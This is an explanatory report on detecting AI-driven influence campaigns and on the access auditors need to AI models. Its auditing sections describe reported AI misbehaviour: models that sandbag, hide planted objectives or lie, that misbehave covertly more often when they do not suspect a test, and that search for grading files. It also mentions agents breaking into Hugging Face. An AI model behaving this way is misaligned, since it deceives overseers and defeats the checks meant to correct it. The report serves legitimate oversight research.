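| AI provider's logs | The provider | Little, if one customer wrote all the versions | Deleted logs, rival providers, open-weight models |

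### What investigators have found

AI providers can use their logs to connect activity that no single platform could. In early 2025, OpenAI found a Chinese operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), said the company could not have linked the two without seeing how the operators used its models. This is plausible, since the comments and articles had little in common in public, though OpenAI has an interest in stressing the value of its own monitoring.

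OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 that began with AI-generated social media posts. The operators wrote prompts in Russian, reached ChatGPT through VPNs and told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Their posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel that published an index of countries' "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author.

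Most of the social media posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category Three means the campaign used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

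Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a much more successful Russian operation, which the company named Dark Clark. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and these reports gave OpenAI an inside view of the operation. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for.

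In Peru, the operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After Polish media covered the story, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given.

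The operators' reports are good evidence that the operation existed but poor evidence of its effects. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. The Peruvian and Polish reactions are more convincing because other people recorded them.

The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. In at least one case, a platform's transparency settings showed that a journalist's accounts were based in Iran. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Placed stories are a problem for network detection because once a real newspaper has published one, genuine readers spread it and there may be few fake accounts to find.

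Outsiders can sometimes find a network without access to logs. In November 2026, researchers at McGill University described nearly 300 Instagram and TikTok accounts that used deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations) of real commentators to inflame the trade dispute between Canada and the United States. The videos had about 20 million views. The Straits Times' *Aim is to ‘polarise’* reports that some accounts were registered in China and that most posts appeared around midday in Asia. Searching for a common message would have been less useful, since some videos blamed Ottawa and others blamed Washington. The researchers could not establish whether the motive was propaganda or money.

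Providers cannot monitor open-weight models that operators download and run themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that attributes thousands of fake accounts to Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms. They ran agents on downloadable Chinese models, and the agents opened accounts and posted on their own. One of the firms, IntelEye, says it was doing defensive research, which the accounts' behaviour alone could not confirm or rule out. It bought 10,000 accounts, but says that only about 1,000 worked and that their attempts to boost engagement were not very successful.

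### The Reddit experiment

People who meet AI accounts often fail to recognise them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the target's age, gender and politics from earlier posts.

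The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators informed the members in April 2025. In their draft paper, the researchers wrote that users had never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-written. This is limited evidence that users didn't notice, because under the forum's rules, members had to message the moderators about suspected AI use instead of accusing each other. The researchers also claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, but they decided not to publish the paper after widespread criticism, so the figure was never peer reviewed.

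Reddit later said it had detected many of the fake accounts itself. The company could see technical signals that the people in the conversations could not.

### Can software recognise AI-written text?

Detectors of AI-written text look for statistical habits, such as a preference for predictable words. Short posts contain little evidence of these habits. OpenAI's own detector, released in 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. Some companies now claim false-positive rates of 1% or less for long English documents. Those rates give little indication of how detectors perform on social media, where *TeleTwin* describes their reliability on short posts in several languages as limited. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms on a large platform.

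Combining the scores of an account's last 100 posts helps less than it might, because a person whose formal or non-native English triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* recommends testing separately for each language and dialect, with the help of local speakers.

Results for video can be just as poor. Only 4% of the accounts in the McGill study triggered TikTok's warning about synthetic content. TikTok introduced a new deepfake detection tool after the study, on 20 November 2026, so the figure doesn't describe its current system.

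### Watermarks and origin records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the AI system adds while it generates something. In one common design for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count how many of the *n* tokens come from the favoured half, *g*, and compare this with the half expected by chance:

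$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 200 of 300 tokens come from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favours, *z* is about 5.8, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score as high. If 20 of 30 do, the proportion is the same but *z* is only 1.8, and about one unmarked post in 20 would score as high. A watermark can therefore be strong evidence that a model wrote an article, but it is nearly useless for a tweet. Paraphrasing and translation also weaken it, and people who run open-weight models can leave it out.

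A signed origin record is a statement of how and when a file was made, which the camera or software attaches along with a hash of the content and a digital signature. False matches are practically impossible, but a screenshot or an upload that strips the file's metadata loses the record, so a missing record doesn't establish how a file was made.

EU law now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark outputs in a machine-readable form. Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this transitional period has ended, so the marking duty covers older systems too.

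A voluntary EU code describes how to comply. According to *2 december* in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, the code generally asks for at least two machine-readable layers in images, audio and video, including signed and time-stamped data, and for watermarks in all but the shortest texts. Breaches of the rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

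Deployers have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Private individuals who use AI outside their work are exempt. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to add a label.

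### AI-made and deceptive are different findings

Even a perfect detector would show only how someone made a post. A campaigner might use AI to correct her English and publish the result under her own name without deceiving anyone. The Burke Institute's articles were deceptive even though OpenAI's models had not written them and many were copies of genuine academic work. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) therefore studies how narratives spread rather than attributing authorship.

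To prove deception, an investigator needs evidence of a false identity, a hidden sponsor or a false claim. Several accounts with the same AI watermark might belong to honest users of the same popular chatbot. If they also share a device and pretend to be strangers in different cities, the case is much stronger, and the watermark adds little to it.

### Getting data from the platforms

Much of this evidence belongs to the platforms. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to obtain data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

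Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, confirms that researchers at non-profit organisations also qualify.

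Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include the technical links between accounts. Researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides whether to grant them "vetted" status for a particular project. Ireland's coordinator decides for 15 of the 25 designated services (Coimisiún na Meán, *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025). Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the European Union's detailed rules allow researchers to request data that the catalogues leave out.

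The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data that day and was refused on 19 February 2026. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the researchers report that they failed five of the seven criteria, including proof of their independence and of adequate data security. Two of the researchers had already taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so unfamiliarity with the system was probably not the problem. In May 2026, the Commission and national coordinators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first vetted requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

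Waiting nearly four months for a first answer on vetted access is too slow for a campaign that appears weeks before an election. Vetted access is better suited to studying past campaigns, provided the platform has kept the data after removing the accounts. Public data is quicker to use when platforms cooperate. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the DSA, and Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes the decision as limiting how far platforms can restrict researchers' access to public data.

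Researchers can also work without the platform's help by creating test accounts with chosen ages, locations and interests, then recording what the platform recommends to each. This can show whether a campaign's posts reach certain kinds of users, but not who runs the campaign or how many real people see it. The method may breach the platform's terms.

Data donation gives a more realistic picture. Volunteers download their viewing histories, as EU data protection law entitles them to do, and give them to researchers. The volunteers may differ from other users, and the method needs very large groups to find small campaigns. If a campaign reaches one user in 10,000, a random group of 1,000 donors has about a 10% chance of including anyone who saw it. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 30,000 donors.

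## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor depends on an AI model's developer for access, much as researchers depend on a social media platform. The auditor can test an assistant for manipulation with an ordinary account, but needs the system prompt to establish who set the assistant's goal and the weights to re-run its answers. Developers have reasons to refuse access to both, so an auditor needs to know which claims require them.

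### Levels of access

Access to the model itself comes in four levels, and each normally includes the ones before it:

1. With outputs only (black-box access), the auditor sends requests and reads the answers. One dangerous answer refutes the claim that a model always refuses, but a thousand refusals don't prove it.
2. Output probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each token. Two models may both refuse a request at the first attempt, though one would refuse 99% of the time and the other 60%. The probabilities can reveal the difference without hundreds of attempts.
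3. Internal activity is the set of numbers that the model's layers calculate while it processes text. It can help to settle claims about why a model gave an answer, such as whether it was lying or mistaken.
4. With the weights and the ability to retrain, the auditor can test the claim that a model cannot do something. If a little training brings out a dangerous ability, the model was hiding it or came close to having it.

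An auditor can also have any of four kinds of access to the model's surroundings without having its weights. Training data can show that a developer taught the model a behaviour. System instructions show what the operator asked for, and usage logs show what happened in real conversations. Staff and documents can show what the company knew about a risk and whether it followed its own procedures.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access when an audit claims to provide more confidence, and they define four levels of assurance. They describe the first as the peak of current practice, and in January 2026 they considered the top two not yet feasible. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

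### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't get deeper access might compensate with more queries or a more powerful analysis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well this works. They trained probes, small neural networks that carry out an audit using whatever information the auditor has. They tested every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size.

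| | Unfairness | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Does the reported answer belong to the auditor's query or to another one? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | The same | Text, token probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
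| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 per model |
| Weights in the probe | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |

The second task, which Goyal and colleagues call "manipulation detection", is to detect whether a developer has falsified evidence to mislead an auditor. It does not cover influence on users.

In the first task, the probe estimates the gap

$$\Delta = |\bar f_1 - \bar f_0|,$$

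where the two terms are the model's average predictions for the two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. More queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 4 to 10 points when the probe had at least 10,000 weights. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

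Falsified answers gave the opposite result. The simulated developer replaced the model's response with its response to a similar input that received the opposite prediction. A probe given only predictions had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 8 points, the hidden layer nearest the output 6, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 5. The gain from the layer nearest the input is plausible because early layers retain more information about the query the model actually processed. Using more than about 100 queries improved results little, and larger probes rarely helped.

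For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used an existing set of replies in which language models told the truth or lied about simple facts, such as whether a word is the name of a city. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction to lie. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 13 points on average, and each further layer added at most 1 point.

The researchers drew level curves to find out when one resource can replace another. Each curve connects combinations of resources that give equally good audits. If a curve runs from "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can trade depth of access for number of queries. If it runs parallel to the axis for a resource, more of that resource does not improve the audit. The table compares two such combinations in the lie-detection task, using the largest probe and the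 average AUROC of 64 runs.

| Model | 3,000 replies with token probabilities | 100 replies with one hidden layer as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 88.3% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 27B | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| Llama 70B | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 72B | 88.4% | 98.3% |

For Gemma, the two combinations lie on almost the same curve, so 2,900 extra replies helped the detector about as much as the hidden layer did. For Qwen, the extra replies helped much less than the hidden layer. If a regulator tested only Gemma and decided to give auditors extra replies instead of the hidden layer, auditors of Qwen would have a much worse detector than they could have had.

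Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With all the replies and full access, the average AUROC fell from 99% to 67%. When the model lied by choosing a wrong answer to such a question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Probes with access to hidden layers usually did slightly worse on these new lies when trained on more replies of the original kind. An auditor with deeper access can therefore score excellently on familiar lies and still have little ability to recognise new ones.

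The study is a useful guide to which resources matter, but its numbers may not apply to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks take just five numbers as input. The researchers also knew the right answers and could train their probes on them, while a real auditor often faces a single model whose lies nobody has labelled. "Computing power" here means the size of the probe, so the study does not measure the value of being able to run or retrain a large model. Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, since another method might do better with the same resources. For example, an auditor with the weights could catch falsified answers without a probe by re-running the queries.

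### Searching for planted behaviour

Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. Its *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which introduced a joint paper of the same name, argued that rigorous evaluations should include techniques for looking inside a model, because these can help explain its behaviour and justify more confidence in its safety. Researchers have since tested this idea by planting a secret behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it.

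In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The team that failed had only black-box access, while a successful team had the weights and training data. One failure is weak evidence, but it fits the 2024 argument that auditors need more than black-box access.

Later that year, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by including harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the other three odd habits or other features that might look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly. It accused all three harmless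 models of sandbagging and declared only one model fit for deployment, which was in fact a sandbagger.

The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed and cleared one harmless model, but they also lost confidence in their one correct accusation, so their score rose only to two out of five. Retraining was still the most useful technique. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the auditors ran out of time to try this on one of the relevant tests. Retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

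This ambiguity hardly matters to a developer that only wants to know how capable its model is, but an auditor who wants to accuse the developer or its model of deception needs stronger evidence. The game involved one team of auditors and few models, so it cannot provide reliable error rates.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so they could repeat the experiment many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

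The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued outside its usual chat format. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also needed no access to internal activity. Tools that used internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confession.

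In one case that shows why the results were mixed, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in one of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, eight of 16 with a tool that identified themes in the model's internal activity, and 15 of 16 with the best black-box tool. In other cases, the internal activity contained a relevant clue that the agent failed to understand.

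These results weaken the claim that auditors always need to see inside a model, but they don't refute it. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human specialist might make better use of the internal evidence. The best black-box tools also require more control than a normal chat window offers, but a developer could grant it without revealing the weights. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that had none, which was the main failure in Taylor and colleagues' game.

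Retraining may also help reveal planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed the planted behaviour when given a suitable prompt, so the result is little evidence about the other six. Even for models like those seven, seven successes out of seven are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 35%.

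### Models that notice they are being tested

All testing depends on a model behaving in use as it does in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. An auditor would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.2%. Running ten times as many queries would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong, so more queries can't replace access in this case unless the auditor can make the tests look like real use.

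Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports evidence that OpenAI's model o3 is less likely to misbehave covertly when its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. When researchers removed such passages from the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, the share of cases with covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outside testers with ordinary access can't edit a model's reasoning, so they couldn't have run this experiment.

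Models may also recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. According to Apollo, Anthropic found signs of such awareness in 0.8% of cases when it read Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning, but in 6.5% when it examined the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. Some models searched their test environment for the file containing the grading program.

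Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, the ability to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's internal representations of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also proposes that they get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo conducts such evaluations itself, so it has a stake in how much access evaluators get, but the o3 experiment is good evidence for its position.

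Usage logs partly avoid the problem because they record real conversations, not tests. But they can reveal only harm that has already begun, and rare harm is hard to find in them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends giving outside evaluators standard access, strengthening safeguards after release, and keeping models' reasoning readable by people.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets, users' conversations and the weights themselves. The risk is real at every level of access. People have used even ordinary access to infer details of a model's design, extract its training data and train imitations, as Goyal and colleagues note, and theft of the weights would be worse.

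Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an audit therefore has to protect both sides' confidential information.

The simplest arrangement is an on-site room, where the auditors use the developer's computers and leave with only the notes and results that both sides have agreed on. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team see the most sensitive information, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An on-site inquiry need not take much staff time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which is at most 18 person-days of work. But they could investigate only seven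 agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to that model than a customer normally has.

With supervised queries, the developer runs the auditor's tests and returns only certain results. The lie-detection experiment suggests that these results could be quite limited. The researchers took a layer's activity, 5,120 to 8,192 numbers for each token, averaged it over the reply, and compressed it to 256 numbers. Probes using only those 256 numbers still worked well on familiar lies. A developer might be willing to share 256 numbers per reply, or only the probe's verdict, but the auditor would then need proof that they came from the right model and the right query.

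Sealed computing could provide that proof. The auditor's tests and the developer's model would run inside a trusted execution environment, where neither side would see the other's secrets. The sealed mode slowed a model only slightly in the test described earlier, but that test did not include an audit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the security measures needed for remote evaluations that go beyond black-box access. In May 2026, Apollo still expected the research community to work out the technical details of isolated environments for such evaluations.

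Logs need redaction to protect users, but removing personal details can remove evidence of manipulation. If a filter deletes "Money is extremely tight for me right now" as private financial information, nobody can see that the assistant's next sentence exploited the user's money trouble. A safer approach would be to replace names and account numbers, keep the rest, and let the auditor choose conversations at random from a complete log that the developer has already hashed. A few auditors could then read disputed passages in full on-site.

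In the experiments, skilled work was a larger burden than computation. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged three of them. Extracting the internal activity of all four language models for the main lie-detection experiment took a total of 2.4 chip-hours.

In all of these arrangements, the public has to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Apollo Research argues that an outside reviewer who examines sensitive material and publishes only the finding can still make a developer's claims more credible. The size of that effect depends on the reviewer's independence as well as their access.

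### Matching access to the claim

The table gives the least access that could reasonably settle each type of claim, judging by the evidence so far.

| Claim | Least sufficient access | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The service can give a particular harmful answer | Outputs | How often it does so in real use |
| The service treats two groups differently | Outputs, with enough queries | Whether the model or the operator is the cause |
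| The service runs the approved model, and the developer's evidence is genuine | Re-execution with the weights, or attestation | Requests that the log or the attested system leaves out |
| The model is lying in a particular reply | Internal activity from at least one layer, with labelled examples of similar lies | Unfamiliar kinds of lies |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The ability to retrain it | Whether the auditor trained it well enough |
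| The model behaves as well in use as in tests | Internal activity and editable reasoning, plus usage logs | Rare or well-hidden differences |
| The operator told the model to push a product | System instructions, with proof that they were in use | Other influences, such as connected documents |
| The developer taught the model a harmful behaviour | Training data and records | Whether the developer intended it |
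| Users suffered a certain amount of harm | Usage logs and evidence of what users did next | Deleted or redacted records |
| The company knew of a risk and followed its procedures | Documents and interviews with staff | Missing documents and dishonest answers |
| The model has no harmful hidden behaviour of any kind | None of these levels is sufficient yet | Behaviour that no auditor thought to look for |

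## Who audits, with what powers and on what terms

An auditor gains access to a company in one of three ways: the company invites the auditor, the law requires the company to hire one, or a public body acts as the auditor and uses a legal power to demand the evidence.

When a developer invites outsiders to audit it, a contract sets almost all of the terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, a developer may bring in outside assessors at the times and in the depth most likely to produce useful results. The Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests and conclusions, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders use their own methods. A confirmatory assessment is unlikely to reveal a risk that the developer never tested for.

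Audits by invitation can start quickly, and a company may show a trusted auditor more than any law could make it hand over. But the auditor has to think about being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

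| | Invitation | Legal duty to hire an auditor | Public body's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an audit happens | The company | The law | The public body |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | Usually the company, within legal limits | The public body |
| Who sets the scope | The contract | The law sets a minimum | The public body, within its powers |
| Who controls publication | The contract | The law can require a public report | The public body, subject to secrecy rules |
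| Main weakness | The company can narrow or end the audit | The company still pays the auditor | The body may lack skilled staff |

### When the law requires an audit

The DSA, the EU law that gives researchers access to data from very large platforms and search engines, also requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Article 37). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the DSA, including its duties to assess and reduce the risks of its recommender systems. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions. It must also publish the report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information.

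The law limits the company's choice of auditor. The audit firm can't sell the company other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

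Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results on only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. A law that requires companies to hire auditors therefore needs someone who can determine which companies it covers.

Two California bills from 2025 tried to regulate the auditors as well. An early draft of SB 813 let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would make auditors who carry out legally required AI audits enrol with a state agency, which would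 publish their details and take complaints about them. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it wouldn't by itself give auditors access to anything.

### When a public body can demand evidence

The strongest powers over AI models themselves are in Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act. They apply to providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The articles work in sequence:

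1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
2. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an ordinary software connection or by other technical means, including access to source code.
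3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses information or access, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The three articles don't mention staff interviews or office visits, so a Commission evaluator could find it harder to learn what employees know than an auditor invited by the company under a good contract. The articles also don't require the Commission to publish its findings.

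The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exempt some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but they also state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could dispute how this applies to a powerful model it has never placed on the market.

Articles 91 to 93 concern models, so they are of limited use against an airline that tells its assistant to exploit customers who are short of money. National authorities can investigate the assistant, using powers the AI Act gives them from the EU's general product-safety rules. These powers include demanding documents, making unannounced inspections and obtaining samples under a false identity. An authority could run the matched-account test described earlier under false identities, then demand the system prompt if the results suggested exploitation.

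### A voluntary accord

In the United States, the main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord has four safety measures, including independent evaluation, but according to The Indian Express, it does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it is not legally enforceable.

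| Basis | Who must comply | What the examiner may see | What becomes public | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | All relevant data and premises | The report, without confidential parts | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Data on whom the tool selects | A summary of the results | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
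| AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents, the model and source code | Whatever the Commission decides to publish | Fine of up to 3% or €15 million; possible withdrawal |
| AI Act, national inspections | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Documents, premises and undercover samples | Depends on the authority | Penalties set by national law |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the company agrees to | Criticism |

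Local Law 144 and the national inspections cover particular systems in use. The DSA covers both systems and company procedures. Articles 91 to 93 cover the model behind a deployment, but usually not an operator's instructions to it. The accord mostly covers procedures. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its "safety controls".

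### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months with staff-like access. The idea became prominent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring such evaluators into his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

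On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines descriptions from ITPro, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff |
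| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

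OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors. This first phase focuses on training and internal use, so it won't establish whether ChatGPT manipulates customers.

Apollo's assessment is the most fully described. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
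- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Subversion here means secretly undermining the developer's controls. The third claim is directly about deployment, and testing cannot prove it, because the evidence is in the records of what agents did at work. If all six researchers work full time, the assessment will take about 480 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

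OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to check, because an unfavourable document may also contain trade secrets, and Apollo may not know that the document exists.

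OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Suppose 10 of 200 relevant employees know that a monitor often fails. If Apollo chose 15 of the 200 at random, it would have about a 55% chance of interviewing at least one of those ten. If OpenAI chose the 15, the chance could be zero, even without bad intent, because managers tend to suggest the people who know the official procedures best.

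Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If OpenAI withheld those records and declined to confirm the engineer's account, readers would learn only that some information was missing.

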